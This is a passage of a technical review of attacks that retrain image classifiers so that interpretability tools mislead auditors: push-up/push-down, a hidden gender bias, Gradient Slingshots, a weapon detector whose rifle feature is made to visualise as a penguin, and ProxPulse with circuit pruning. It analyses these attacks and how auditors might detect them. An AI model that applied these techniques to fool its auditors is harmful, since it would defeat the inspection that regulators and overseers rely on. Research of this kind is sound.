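Push-up disturbed the channels less than push-down did, even though Nanfack and colleagues had expected it to be the harder attack because it prescribes the new images. The average Kendall correlation was 0.654 for push-up and 0.530 for push-down. The difference is likely because push-up can leave a channel's original top images where they are and raise a few others above them, while push-down has to suppress the channel's strongest responses. Push-up's average CLIP-δ was also lower, at 0.150, but that score can understate what an auditor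 would notice. In channel 170, goldfish replaced all but one of the six strongest images, most of which had been peacocks, yet CLIP-δ was only 0.070.

If every neuron in a layer seems to detect goldfish, an auditor learns nothing about the layer, which is the harm Nanfack and colleagues have in mind. The auditor would also have good reason to suspect tampering. An owner who wanted to hide the tampering would do better to choose a different, believable decoy for each channel. The published experiments used one decoy class for the whole layer, so they don't show how well separate decoys would work.

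AlexNet is old and fairly simple. Nanfack and colleagues also ran push-down on EfficientNet, which is newer and more accurate, attacking one convolutional block near the end of the network. The scores were slightly worse for the auditor than at AlexNet's conv5, with a CLIP-δ of 0.262 and a Kendall correlation of 0.503, and the top five images of the randomly chosen channels all changed. The team reports similar findings for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which lacks the usual convolutional layers.

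### Checking whether a role has moved to another neuron

Push-down on a whole layer can also be solved trivially by swapping channels. Suppose channel 12 detects dogs and channel 40 detects wheels. If the two channels swap both their incoming weights and their outgoing weights to the next layer, the network's output stays exactly the same. Each channel now has different top images, so the attack appears to have worked, but an auditor who checks the whole layer will still find a dog detector and a wheel detector. Nanfack and colleagues call this the whack-a-mole problem.

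Their test looks for the old role of channel j among all the other channels of the altered layer. One version, CLIP-W, takes the highest CLIP similarity between the old top images of channel j and the new top images of any other channel. It divides this by the highest similarity that existed before the attack:

CLIP-W = max S(old j, new i) / max S(old j, old i), where i is any channel except j.

The denominator accounts for the near-duplicate channels that many layers contain from the start. A value clearly above 1 would mean that some other channel now looks more like the old channel j than any did before. The average for push-down on conv5 was 0.963, and no attack in the table scored above 0.996. The curves for individual conv5 channels show that similarity was usually lower after the attack than before it, and never much higher.

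Channel 193 was the hardest case that Nanfack and colleagues found. After push-down, channel 163 had top images much like the ones channel 193 used to have. But in the original network, channel 90 had already resembled channel 193 about as closely, with a CLIP-W of 0.991. The likeness was therefore probably a redundancy that existed before push-down rather than a role that had moved to channel 163.

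The second version, Kendall-τ-W, replaces the CLIP similarities with Kendall correlations between orderings of the images, and its results are harder to interpret. By the definition in the 2023 version of the paper, an unaltered network should score exactly 1, because the numerator and denominator are then the same. Yet the control in the published table, where the channels hardly changed, scored 0.058. The published values therefore seem to be something other than the defined ratio, so a score far below 1 is not reassuring by itself. It is more useful to compare scores with the control. Push-down on conv5 scored slightly lower than the control, at 0.048, so by this measure too the attack did not make other channels resemble the old ones more. The table has no control for the other layers. Conv1 had the highest score, 0.302, which Nanfack and colleagues attribute to channels that were redundant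 before the attack.

They admit that the measures may be imperfect, because confirming them would require inspecting every channel. The test also compares channels only one to one. The altered network still classifies peacocks, so information about peacocks must still pass through conv5. If a combination of five channels now detects peacocks, none of the five needs to resemble the old detector, and both scores will be low. An auditor would miss this combination by looking at neurons one by one, but might find it by studying directions in activation space. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that the attack did not just shuffle the neurons.

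### What happened to the synthetic images

Nanfack and colleagues also generated synthetic visualisations for several of the attacked channels. These had barely changed, even where the top images were entirely new. The most common difference in conv5 was a gradual variation in brightness or colour across the pattern. In one channel, the synthetic image still suggested cats, although most of the top images were now goldfish. The researchers suspect that the attack mainly changes the weights of the attacked layer, which comes after several steps that shrink the image, but they did not test this.

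The comparison shows that the two forms of activation maximisation can give contradictory accounts of the same neuron. It does not show that synthetic visualisations are harder to manipulate, and Nanfack and colleagues warn against that inference. Neither loss contains a term that concerns these visualisations, so the training was not designed to change them. The evidence that they stayed stable is also informal, consisting of visual comparisons for a small number of channels. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) later changed both kinds of image at once in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*.

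The top images accurately show what the retrained channel responds to most strongly in the dataset, which is now photographs of goldfish. The synthetic image is far from any photograph, and the retraining had little effect on the channel's response to such inputs.

### Hiding a gender bias

The third attack comes closest to what a dishonest company might want. Nanfack and colleagues imagine a company whose model performs well but treats groups of people unequally. A regulator must approve the model before release and examines the images that most activate its neurons. If a neuron seems to detect people but its top images are almost all of men, the regulator may refuse approval. The regulator can notice that the images are skewed but, without the company's gender-labelled dataset, cannot easily measure the skew in the model's decisions.

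They did not plant a bias for this experiment, because the standard AlexNet already had one. ImageNet has three classes for people: baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. For each class they computed two differences between the gender groups. The first is the gap in how often the model assigns the class at all,

DDI = |P(predicted c | group 0) − P(predicted c | group 1)|,

where DDI stands for difference of disparate impact. The second, the difference of equal opportunity or DEO, is the same gap among people who really belong to the class. For baseball players the DEO was 76.92 percentage points, which means that the model recognised players of one gender far more often than players of the other.

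The labels came from the ImageNet People Subtree, a collection of 14,865 pictures annotated with gender, race and age. Nanfack and colleagues used three quarters of it for the attack and kept the rest for testing. They chose the neurons using MILAN, a tool that describes in words what a neuron responds to. Searching its descriptions of the penultimate layer for "faces", "skin", "person", "human" and "people" gave 200 neurons. They attacked all 200 together because a bias removed from one neuron might otherwise have appeared in another.

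An obvious approach would be to balance the top images directly, by making the strongest activations equal for both groups. They found that this did not carry over to new pictures, because it adjusts only the extreme end of the distribution. They matched the whole distribution more loosely instead. For each neuron j and each group g, let μ be the average activation and ρ the average of the squared activation. The manipulation loss is

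M(θ) = Σⱼ [(μ₀ⱼ − μ₁ⱼ)² + (ρ₀ⱼ − ρ₁ⱼ)²].

When it reaches zero, the neuron's activations have the same mean and variance for both groups. Nanfack and colleagues used the values before the ReLU function because ReLU would have hidden all differences below zero. Equal means and variances do not guarantee equal extremes, so the top images might still not look more balanced.

The attack made the neurons' top images more balanced by gender on the pictures kept for testing. The balance of a set of top images is the number of pictures from the minority group divided by the number from the majority group, so 0 means that only one gender appears and 1 means equal numbers. After the attack, fewer neurons had a low balance and more had a high one. In unit 800, for example, the balance of the top 30 images almost doubled. The attack worked best on neurons with a severe bias and on pictures with few people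 in them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two groups' activations, also fell sharply, most of all in neurons where it had been large.

The model's decisions changed far less:

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 56.45 | 56.56 |
| Baseball player, DDI | 3.38 | 3.14 |
| Baseball player, DEO | 76.92 | 73.07 |
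| Bridegroom, DDI | 2.67 | 1.90 |
| Bridegroom, DEO | 12.34 | 12.34 |
| Scuba diver, DDI | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Scuba diver, DEO | 5.26 | 5.26 |

Nanfack and colleagues describe the changes as relative differences of at most 1 per cent for DDI and 4 per cent for DEO, but the figures fit that description only if these are percentage points. In relative terms, the DDI for bridegrooms fell by 29 per cent, though from a low starting value. The DEO figures probably also rest on few photographs, since the whole test set has only about 3,700. A different result for one picture out of 26 would account for the entire change for baseball players. Still, a gap of 73 points is little better than one of 77, and a regulator who relied on the top images would have seen a fairer model than the one users would get.

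The objective had no term that explicitly preserved bias, but the preservation loss was enough to keep the model biased, because a model that reproduces the old outputs also reproduces their inequalities. The 200 neurons did become less sensitive to gender on average, so their new top images are not simply false. The bias must therefore reach the output in some other way. It may do so through differences that the mean and variance do not capture, or through the roughly 3,900 neurons in the same layer that the attack left out because MILAN's descriptions of them did not mention people.

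## Retraining a model so that the synthetic image becomes a chosen picture

Nanfack and colleagues retrained AlexNet so that its channels had new top images, but the channels' synthetic visualisations hardly changed. Gradient Slingshots, which Bareeva and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, retrains a model so that the search for a synthetic image ends at a picture the model's owner has chosen. The method is meant to leave the unit's responses to photographs unchanged.

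Geirhos and colleagues had already made a unit's synthetic image show a chosen picture by adding parts to a network. Their fooling circuit contains a small classifier that separates photographs from synthetic images. The circuit passes on the original unit's response for photographs and another unit's response for synthetic images, so the other unit's visualisation appears instead. To show an arbitrary picture, they stored it in the weights of one filter as large as the whole input. In a ResNet-50, they also added filters that stay near zero for photographs but respond very strongly during the search for a synthetic image. Bareeva and colleagues expect the fooling circuit to reproduce a target more exactly than their own method, but an auditor who knows the standard ResNet-50 architecture can find the extra parts.

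### Changing a unit only along the search path

The search for a synthetic image takes a few hundred or a few thousand small steps, so it visits very few of the inputs that a network could receive. An owner who knows where the search starts can choose the image where it ends and retrain the network to change the unit's response only on the inputs between the two.

Bareeva and colleagues describe this region in the coordinates q that the optimiser adjusts, usually Fourier coefficients, where η(q) is the corresponding picture. Let s be the average starting point and q* the coordinates of the target image. The slingshot zone is a ball around s, meant to be large enough to contain the likely starting points. The landing zone is a ball around q*. The tunnel T joins the two balls and consists of every straight line from a point b in the slingshot zone to a point l in the landing zone:

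T = {(1 − t)·b + t·l, with t between 0 and 1}.

Finding s takes no guesswork. The standard software libraries draw each starting coordinate from a normal distribution with mean zero, so s = 0.

Inside the tunnel, the owner wants the steepest way up to lead towards the target from every point. The new response φ should therefore have the gradient

∇φ(q) = γ(q* − q),

where γ is a positive constant. This works like a stretched spring: the pull is strongest far from the target and fades to nothing at the target itself. With a single coordinate, a target at 10 and γ = 0.1, the slope is 1 at q = 0, 0.5 at q = 5 and 0 at q = 10. Integrating the gradient gives

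φ(q) = −(γ/2)·‖q* − q‖² + C,

and differentiating this expression gives γ(q* − q) again. The graph is an upside-down bowl with its top at the target. In the example it rises from C − 5 at the start to C at the target. Outside the tunnel, the unit should keep its original response f.

The constant C disappears in the derivative, so it can have any value, and activation maximisation can end at a target image that does not maximise the unit's response. Suppose a spider detector responds at 12 to a photograph of a spider and C is 5. The search still ends at the target, because it starts inside the tunnel, where every step leads towards the target. The goldfish decoys had to outrank every other photograph in the dataset, but a target for Gradient Slingshots only has to be where the search stops.

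The construction is idealised in two ways. A network's response is continuous, so it cannot jump from f to φ at the wall of the tunnel and will fall between them for some inputs near the wall. Bareeva and colleagues also describe the reshaped region as distinct from natural images, which is not quite true when the target is a photograph, because the landing zone then surrounds a natural image.

### Why the search ends at the target

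Inside the tunnel, one step of gradient ascent with step size ε is

qᵢ₊₁ = qᵢ + εγ(q* − qᵢ).

Subtracting q* from both sides gives

qᵢ₊₁ − q* = (1 − εγ)(qᵢ − q*).

If εγ lies between 0 and 1, each step moves the search straight towards the target and multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. The line from the starting point to the target lies within the tunnel, so the same formula applies at every step. After n steps the remaining distance is (1 − εγ)ⁿ times the original, which tends to zero as n grows. With εγ = 0.1, about 12 per cent of the distance remains after 20 steps and about 0.5 per cent after 50.

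Bareeva and colleagues prove this as a lemma, which holds only under strict conditions. The retrained unit must match φ exactly throughout the tunnel. The search must start in the slingshot zone, so the owner has to know the distribution of starting points. The optimiser must use plain gradient ascent with a step size below 1/γ, and it must not shift, rotate or otherwise disturb the image between steps.

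None of the experiments met all these conditions, so the shrinking percentages describe the theory rather than the actual searches. Every search capped the length of the gradient at 1, a common safeguard against very large steps. The product εγ was 1 or more in every setting except one, and it reached 10 in two of them. A product above 2 would normally make the search overshoot the target by more each time, but with the cap, plain gradient ascent moves towards the target at a steady pace and may then hover nearby. The searches on the larger networks used Adam, which rescales the steps differently.

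The starting points are also a problem. Their noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate, and for the larger networks the published radius of the slingshot zone is also 0.01. The deviations add up across coordinates, so a typical starting point for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels lies about 3.9 from the centre. If the radius is a Euclidean distance, as in the definition, practically every search starts outside the zone. If the radius applies to each coordinate separately, about a third of the coordinates still fall outside. The attack can succeed only if the retrained network behaves in much the same way beyond the region where the lemma applies, and only experiments can establish that.

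### Fitting the network to the slope

To reshape a real network, the owner draws random points q from the tunnel at each training step and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the manipulation loss

M(θ) = average of ‖∇f_θ(η(q)) − γ(q* − q)‖².

This loss compares the slope that the unit has with the slope that it should have. Bareeva and colleagues liken the approach to physics-informed neural networks, which researchers train to satisfy a differential equation. Training on a slope means differentiating something that is already a derivative, which can be difficult in some architectures. An alternative loss therefore compares heights:

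M(θ) = average of (f_θ(η(q)) + (γ/2)·‖q* − q‖² − C)².

The height-based loss is zero when the unit's response equals φ at every sampled point. The owner now has to choose C, which Bareeva and colleagues set to 1. They used this loss for the two transformers they attacked, where retraining took one minute and five minutes on a single graphics processor. Slope-based retraining of a ResNet-50 took three hours, though it also made more passes over more photographs. The height-based loss was less effective in convolutional networks.

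The preservation loss is

P(θ) = w · average of (f_θ(x) − f(x))² + (1 − w) · average of ‖g_θ(x) − g(x)‖²,

where x runs over photographs and g(x) is the list of all activations in the unit's layer. The weight w gives extra importance to the manipulated unit, whose response the manipulation loss is most likely to disturb. The full objective is α·P(θ) + (1 − α)·M(θ). Here α is the weight of preservation, whereas in Nanfack and colleagues' objective it was the weight of manipulation.

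Unlike distillation, this loss keeps a layer's activations close to their original values. In most of the experiments, though, the unit was in the output layer, so, as with distillation, nothing directly constrained the earlier layers. The owner does not need the whole training set. For the ResNet-50, Bareeva and colleagues used photographs from 64 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including the unit's own class and the target's. They had to search for a suitable α, because too much weight on preservation leaves the visualisation unchanged and too little damages the classifier. The values they used ranged from 0.025 to 0.9995 across five classifiers.

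They first tried the method on a problem whose whole result they could plot. A small network learned to separate points in a disc of radius 2 around the origin from points in a ring between radius 4 and radius 5. The slingshot zone was centred on (15, −20) and the landing zone on (20, −10), each with a radius of 4, so the whole tunnel lay more than 13 units from any data point. After retraining, the response in the tunnel had roughly the required bowl shape, and a search that started in the slingshot zone ended at the target. The responses to the training points stayed largely the same.

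Even here, the model could not fit the bowl exactly. The manipulated output was a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, but with the chosen γ of 0.025 the bowl should rise by 1.56 between the centre of the slingshot zone and the target. The search evidently works with a rough approximation, though this is an easy case because a wide empty space separates the data from the tunnel.

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

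Bareeva and colleagues then attacked five image classifiers, targeting a unit in the output layer of each. They trained the smallest on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and two others on CIFAR-10 (photographs of 32 by 32 pixels) and TinyImageNet (64 by 64 pixels). The remaining two, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-L/32, were already trained on ImageNet. The table gives averages over 100 searches from different random starting points, before and after retraining.

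| Network | Unit and target | CLIP similarity to the target image | LPIPS distance from the target image | CLIP similarity to a description of the target | CLIP similarity to a description of the unit's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, MNIST | Zero; a cross | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.27 → 0.25 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | Cat; the word "FAKE" | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.25 → 0.16 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.24 |
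| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | Gondola; a combine harvester | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.34 | 0.21 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Wolf spider; a Dalmatian with a tennis ball | 0.53 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 0.29 → 0.23 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | Broccoli; sea lions on rocks | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.29 | 0.28 → 0.25 |

The change within each row is what matters, because the rows are not comparable with one another. A synthetic zero already had a CLIP similarity of 0.88 to the cross before the attack, presumably because simple drawings get high CLIP similarity scores with each other.

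Bareeva and colleagues describe the target as almost perfectly memorised at the two smallest image sizes. The digit classifier's results support this, as the structural similarity between its synthetic image and the target rose from 0.04 to 0.75, where 1 means identical pictures. For VGG-9 the same score reached only 0.33, and the new image was no closer than the old one to the phrase "an image of the word fake" when measured with CLIP. CLIP may be unreliable for lettering 32 pixels wide, since the pixel-by-pixel error fell to a quarter of what it had been.

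The visualisations matched larger target pictures less exactly. The ResNet-18's visualisation reproduced the harvester photograph's overall composition, its colours and some cloud-like textures. Both image measures placed the new image much closer to the target than the old one, but its CLIP similarity to "an image of a gondola boat" fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. The ResNet-50's visualisation showed the Dalmatian's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the tennis ball, but not the arrangement of the photograph. The arrangement was probably lost because a convolutional network responds similarly when the parts of a picture move.

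The transformer gave the opposite result. Its visualisation had the target's layout, with shapes like sea lions on rocks in front of a blue background, but neither image measure improved. Only the text comparisons changed, with the picture now closer to a description of sea lions than to one of broccoli. Here the owner controlled the subject of the explanation and roughly its layout, but not the picture itself, and this much control may be enough for concealment.

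The ResNet-50 result holds for more than one unit. Bareeva and colleagues repeated the attack for each of the first ten ImageNet classes, from tench to ostrich, with the same Dalmatian as the target. CLIP similarity to the target rose in every case, from 0.49–0.57 to 0.65–0.72. Every new image was also closer to the description of a Dalmatian than to the description of the unit's real class.

These searches were harder to manipulate than the lemma's plain gradient ascent. For both ResNets trained on photographs, the visualisation method rotated the image by up to 20 degrees at each step and shrank it by up to a quarter, more than in Olah and colleagues' standard settings. For the transformers, it also added noise and enlarged a random part of the image. So the attack can work despite disturbances that the lemma rules out. But Bareeva and colleagues chose these settings after trying various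 combinations, and acknowledge that they have not tested the attack against every way of producing a synthetic image.

They made one preliminary test with MACO, a different method that is popular for transformers. MACO also searches among Fourier coefficients but restricts the values that the optimiser may choose. They ran it on the ViT-L/32 that they had already manipulated, without retraining the network for MACO. Over 100 runs, the images were again closer to the description of sea lions than to the description of broccoli. They looked like tiled versions of the target, because MACO's recommended settings enlarge 20 to 25 per cent of the image at each step. The retraining seems to have changed the unit's response over a wider region than the path of one search. However, the evidence comes from one unit in one network, and it concerns the subject of the image, not its exact appearance.

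### Which pictures work as targets

How well the attack works also depends on the picture the owner wants to show. Bareeva and colleagues tested this by returning to the gondola unit of the ResNet-18 and changing only the target image. The targets included plain grey and pink images, a sketch of a dog, and photographs of animals and objects.

Retraining failed when the target picture was grey, because grey corresponds to the centre of the starting distribution. The slingshot and landing zones then coincide, and the tunnel shrinks to a small ball. As a result, retraining changes the unit's response only to pictures very close to grey, and the visualisation fails under random rotations and rescaling. An owner therefore cannot hide a feature behind a blank picture simply by making the search stay where it begins.

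The pink image and the sketch, which look unlike the photographs in the training data, also worked less well. Among photographs, targets from the training data did not work clearly better or worse than targets new to the network. The best target was a bird in water whose outline resembled a gondola's. Bareeva and colleagues think it succeeded because the unit already responded to such shapes. Several other targets, including the tiger, the nail and the dog sketch, produced the fine repetitive patterns that often spoil synthetic visualisations.

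These comparisons rest on one unit and usually on one picture of each kind. The fixed retraining settings also put some targets at a disadvantage, whereas an owner would tune the settings to the chosen picture. It still seems plausible that a natural photograph makes the best target, preferably one that shares shapes with whatever the unit really detects. However, shared shapes can also reveal the real feature, which the owner wants to hide. For example, a bird that looks like a gondola hides the boat well, but a toy gun would be a poor disguise for a rifle.

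The retrained unit has to distinguish the target from the other pictures the search might reach, but a convolutional network discards much of a picture's detail as it processes it. Bareeva and colleagues suggest two ways a network could still store the target. One is for the filters to hold it more or less directly, which may be possible when the picture is small because each filter then covers a fairly large part of it. This would explain the close copies on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and would fit the finding that wider networks reproduce the target more closely.

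In networks for larger pictures, the target may instead be built from features the network already has. The ResNet-50 has filters that respond to spotted fur, eyes and the colour green, so retraining only needs to make the spider unit respond to these features too. In a transformer, similar photographs produce similar activations. If the transformer learns to respond to the target's activations, the search can end at any picture that produces nearly the same ones, and that picture will share the target's subject and layout without being a copy.

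This account fits the images well, but the evidence is indirect. The experiments with small pictures also used simpler search methods and different training settings, so picture size is only one possible reason for the better copies. Nobody traced where a retrained network stored the target.

### A weapon detector that ignores assault rifles

The most realistic case combines a faulty model with an explanation that hides the fault. Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector by freezing the image-processing part of CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, and training a small classifier on top of it. They trained the classifier on a public dataset of weapons, 5,000 ImageNet photographs without weapons and 200 photographs of assault rifles from Wikimedia Commons. They deliberately labelled every assault rifle as "non-weapon". The detector recognised 99.30 per cent of other weapons but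 missed every assault rifle.

An auditor might discover this fault by finding a feature for assault rifles and noticing that it pushes the decision towards "non-weapon". Bareeva and colleagues computed such a feature as a direction v in the activation space of layer 22. They averaged the activations for 27 photographs in which a rifle was easy to recognise, and subtracted the average for 500 random ImageNet photographs. The feature separated photographs of rifles from other pictures perfectly (AUROC 1.00), and its synthetic visualisation clearly showed a rifle.

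The researchers chose a photograph of a gentoo penguin as the target and unfroze the transformer for the attack. Retraining used the height-based loss and needed one pass over 200 images of rifles, 200 of penguins and well under 1 per cent of ImageNet. They set w to 1, so the preservation loss protected the rifle feature's response to these photographs but not the responses of the layer's other directions.

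| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles classified as non-weapons (%) | 100 | 100 |
| Other weapons classified as weapons (%) | 99.30 | 98.04 |
| AUROC of the feature for assault rifles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of the feature for gentoo penguins | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| CLIP similarity of the visualisation to the target | 0.60 | 0.88 |

After the attack, the visualisation of the rifle feature showed a different penguin from the one in the target image, but of the same species and with a similar pose and background. The CLIP similarity of 0.88 is the highest that Bareeva and colleagues report for a large network, and it varied little between searches (standard deviation 0.02). The feature still detected assault rifles perfectly, and the detector still let them all pass.

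Retraining had small side effects. The share of other weapons that the detector missed rose from 0.70 to 1.96 per cent, which looks like a slight drop in accuracy but is almost three times as many misses. The feature had distinguished penguins from other pictures no better than chance before retraining, and did a little better afterwards, though that estimate comes from only 40 photographs of penguins.

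Bareeva and colleagues imagine an auditor who first breaks the model's activations down into features, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The auditor then interprets each feature by its synthetic visualisation alone, and finally uses an attribution method to find which features led to a decision. The auditor would find that a rifle counts in favour of "non-weapon" in the original detector, but would conclude that a penguin does in the retrained one, which looks sensible.

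Bareeva and colleagues go too far in calling discovery of the error effectively impossible in that case. Anyone who shows the detector a photograph of an assault rifle will find the error at once, because the attack does not correct the wrong decision. The attack hides the error only from an auditor who does not think to test rifles and relies on the visualisations to suggest what to test.

They also did not carry out the whole audit. They computed the rifle direction v from labelled photographs and manipulated that same direction. An auditor would use a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the retrained model, and one of these might detect rifles without matching v exactly. The manipulation loss shaped the response only along v, so it is an open question whether visualising a nearby direction would show a penguin, a rifle or something else.

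The second stage of this imagined audit does match how some researchers work. *SALVE* (2025) uses activation maximisation, with the usual random disturbances, to interpret the features of a sparse autoencoder. Its objective also penalises large pixel values and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. These penalties change the gradient that the optimiser follows, so the search could leave the tunnel or stop before it reaches the target.

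*Probing the Probes* departs further from the searches that Bareeva and colleagues tested. To visualise the direction for a concept such as "boat", it does not maximise v · g(x) but

v · g(x) / ‖g(x)‖,

which measures how closely the activations point in the direction v, regardless of their overall strength. Gradient Slingshots fixes the value of v · g(x) in the tunnel and leaves ‖g(x)‖ free. The slope of the ratio depends on both, so an optimiser that climbs it need not head for the penguin. Bareeva and colleagues did not test the weapon detector with either objective.

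## Changing both kinds of image, and the circuits built from them

The push-up attack put goldfish among a channel's top images but hardly changed its synthetic image. Gradient Slingshots changed the synthetic image and was designed to leave the response to photographs unchanged. An auditor who compared the two kinds of image might notice the disagreement in either case. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack and colleagues removed this clue with ProxPulse, an attack that changes both kinds at once. They then examined whether visual circuits, the sparse subnetworks that approximate a unit's response, can also mislead. The paper first appeared in 2024 with the subtitle "Effect of Adversarial Model Manipulation". A later version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, has the subtitle "Effect of Model Perturbation".

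### Raising the response around a target

ProxPulse uses the same two-part objective as push-up, with the same preservation loss on the class probabilities. Only the manipulation loss is new. With aⱼ(x) again standing for the activation of channel j, the loss for one image is

ℓⱼ(x) = log(1 + C / aⱼ(x)),

where C is a large constant. If C is 1,000, the loss is 6.9 at an activation of 1, 2.4 at 100 and 0.7 at 1,000. It falls most steeply where the response is weakest, so training concentrates on the channels that respond least to the target. That is useful when the owner wants to change all 256 channels of a layer with the same few targets.

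Nanfack and colleagues set C to 1,000,000, about a thousand times the activations they observed for the original synthetic images. So when a target activates a channel as strongly as the channel's original synthetic image did, the loss is still about 6.9, and training keeps raising the target's activation. Push-up stops much earlier, once the decoys outrank the other training photographs.

ProxPulse also raises the activation around the target x*, and not just at the target itself. It considers all images within a small distance ρ of x*, finds the one with the lowest activation, and raises that:

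M(θ) = Σⱼ Σ max ℓⱼ(x), with x running over the ball of radius ρ around each target x*.

If the weakest point in the ball responds strongly, every other point in it does too. Finding the weakest point exactly would take a separate search for every channel at every training step, so the attack uses a shortcut from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method with a similar inner search. Over a short distance the loss is almost linear, so its highest value in the ball lies close to the point reached by one step of length ρ in the steepest direction:

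ε = ρ · ∇ℓⱼ(x*) / ‖∇ℓⱼ(x*)‖.

Training then lowers ℓⱼ(x* + ε), which costs little more than an ordinary training step.

The search for a synthetic image follows local slopes, so it would probably miss a single isolated peak, but it can climb into a broad region of high activation. Real photographs that share colours and textures with the target also lie in or near such a region, so they rise in the channel's ranking. Both kinds of image change together because the new region has higher activations than the old peak, which Gradient Slingshots does not require.

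This reasoning is sound, but the loss covers a far smaller region than it suggests. The published radius is 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size spread evenly alters each value by about 0.00005, while one brightness level in an ordinary image file is 0.004. Every image in the ball therefore looks identical to the target. If the search reaches a broad region of high activation, the network must have extended its new response well beyond the ball during training. Only a comparison with a radius of zero could show whether using the ball makes any difference.

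### What ProxPulse changed

In the main experiments, Nanfack and colleagues used two photographs as targets for every channel in a layer. With a single target, some of the synthetic images changed little. The table gives averages over the attacked layer, and its last column compares the layer's new synthetic images with one another.

| Layer | CLIP-δ | Kendall correlation | Accuracy before and after (%) | CLIP similarity among the new synthetic images |
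|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv5 | 0.364 | 0.746 | 56.5 → 56.0 | 0.983 |
| AlexNet conv4 | 0.282 | −0.276 | 56.5 → 55.7 | 0.988 |
| ResNet-50, a layer in the first block | 0.126 | −0.377 | 80.3 → 79.6 | 0.975 |

On conv5, the top images changed more in meaning than under push-down, but the channels' overall rankings changed less. The Kendall correlation was 0.746, which means that about 13 per cent of image pairs swapped order. About 64 per cent of pairs swapped on conv4 and about 69 per cent on the ResNet-50, so these channels now rank images closer to the reverse of their original order than to the original order. Nanfack and colleagues accept that the behaviour of the conv4 channels has probably changed. The new explanation may be partly accurate for those channels, because they now detect something different. The classifier can still work because the later layers can adapt to their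 new inputs.

The low CLIP-δ on the ResNet-50 is consistent with the earlier finding that the top images of early layers change little in meaning. ProxPulse also worked on a layer of DenseNet-201 and on one near the end of ResNet-152, where the targets were photographs of New York and Vienna. Accuracy fell by less than 0.4 percentage points on DenseNet-201 and by less than 0.1 on ResNet-152. On AlexNet's conv5, the accuracy losses were spread over most classes. The loss of accuracy may depend heavily on the unit, though. When Bareeva and colleagues later attacked an output unit of a ResNet-50, the model's accuracy was 58.51 per cent after ProxPulse and 75.13 per cent after Gradient Slingshots.

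Almost every synthetic image in an attacked layer became the same pattern. The others were only noise, as some had been before the attack. The pattern shares features with the targets but does not copy them, and the same two targets produced different patterns on conv4 and conv5, so the owner has little control over what the auditor sees. As with the goldfish, the uniformity also reveals the tampering.

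### Finding a circuit by pruning

A unit's visualisation shows what the unit responds to but not how the network computes that response. To find out how, researchers look for a circuit. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) describes a well-known example in which three connections combine detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies into a car detector. Researchers originally chose such connections by hand. Hamblin and colleagues automated the choice and measured how much of the unit's response remains when the other connections are removed.

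The connections in question are kernels. A kernel is the small grid of weights through which one channel influences one channel in the next layer, so a channel with 192 input channels has 192 kernels. To find the circuit for a unit f, Hamblin and colleagues look for a small set of kernels that keeps

Σ |f(x) − f̂(x)|

as low as possible over a sample of photographs, where f̂ is the unit's response after they have set all other kernels to zero. They may not retrain the remaining weights, since the aim is to find something already present in the network.

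There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the method gives each kernel an attribution score and keeps the kernels with the highest scores. One such score, SNIP, is the average over the kernel's weights w of

|w · ∂f/∂w|.

The product estimates how much the unit's response would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 scores 1, while a weight of 3 with a gradient of 0.1 scores only 0.3, because the unit hardly depends on it. In their main comparison, Hamblin and colleagues summed each weight's scores over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class.

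In this literature, "sparsity" means the share of relevant kernels that remain, so a circuit with a sparsity of 0.3 keeps 30 per cent of them. Some units still respond similarly after drastic pruning. One channel in AlexNet's conv3 depends on 12,864 earlier kernels, but a circuit of 13 gave responses highly correlated with the original ones. In an AlexNet that Hamblin and colleagues had trained to use fewer kernels, all 896 channels of the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with their original responses after losing half their kernels.

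In the resulting diagram, each node is a channel, each edge is a kernel, and a synthetic visualisation at each node shows what the channel responds to. A dishonest owner can alter both the pictures at the nodes and the choice of nodes.

### Circuits after ProxPulse

ProxPulse changed the pictures in the circuit but mostly did not change which channels were chosen as nodes. Nanfack and colleagues drew the circuit for channel 37 of conv5 before and after the attack, showing the four strongest channels in each layer. The visualisation of channel 37 changed completely, but at least half of the original channels remained in every earlier layer, and most of those looked much as before. One channel in conv3 remained, but its picture now resembled the new pattern in conv5. For ten random channels of conv5, the rankings of the kernels by attribution score before and after the attack were strongly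 correlated, and the same held for conv4.

When they then pruned the altered network to a sparsity of 0.3, the original visualisation of channel 37 came back almost completely. The influence of ProxPulse on a channel in conv4 also shrank as they removed more kernels. They conclude that the attack makes only a minor modification to the network.

A likely reason is that the scores come from ordinary photographs. Kernels that mainly carry the response to the new pattern contribute little on most photographs, so they score low and pruning removes them early. This suggests a way to detect tampering, but pruning can also change the visualisation in an unmodified network. Hamblin and colleagues found that the 13-kernel circuit for the conv3 channel mainly detected a magenta dot, whereas the original visualisation suggested something far more complex.

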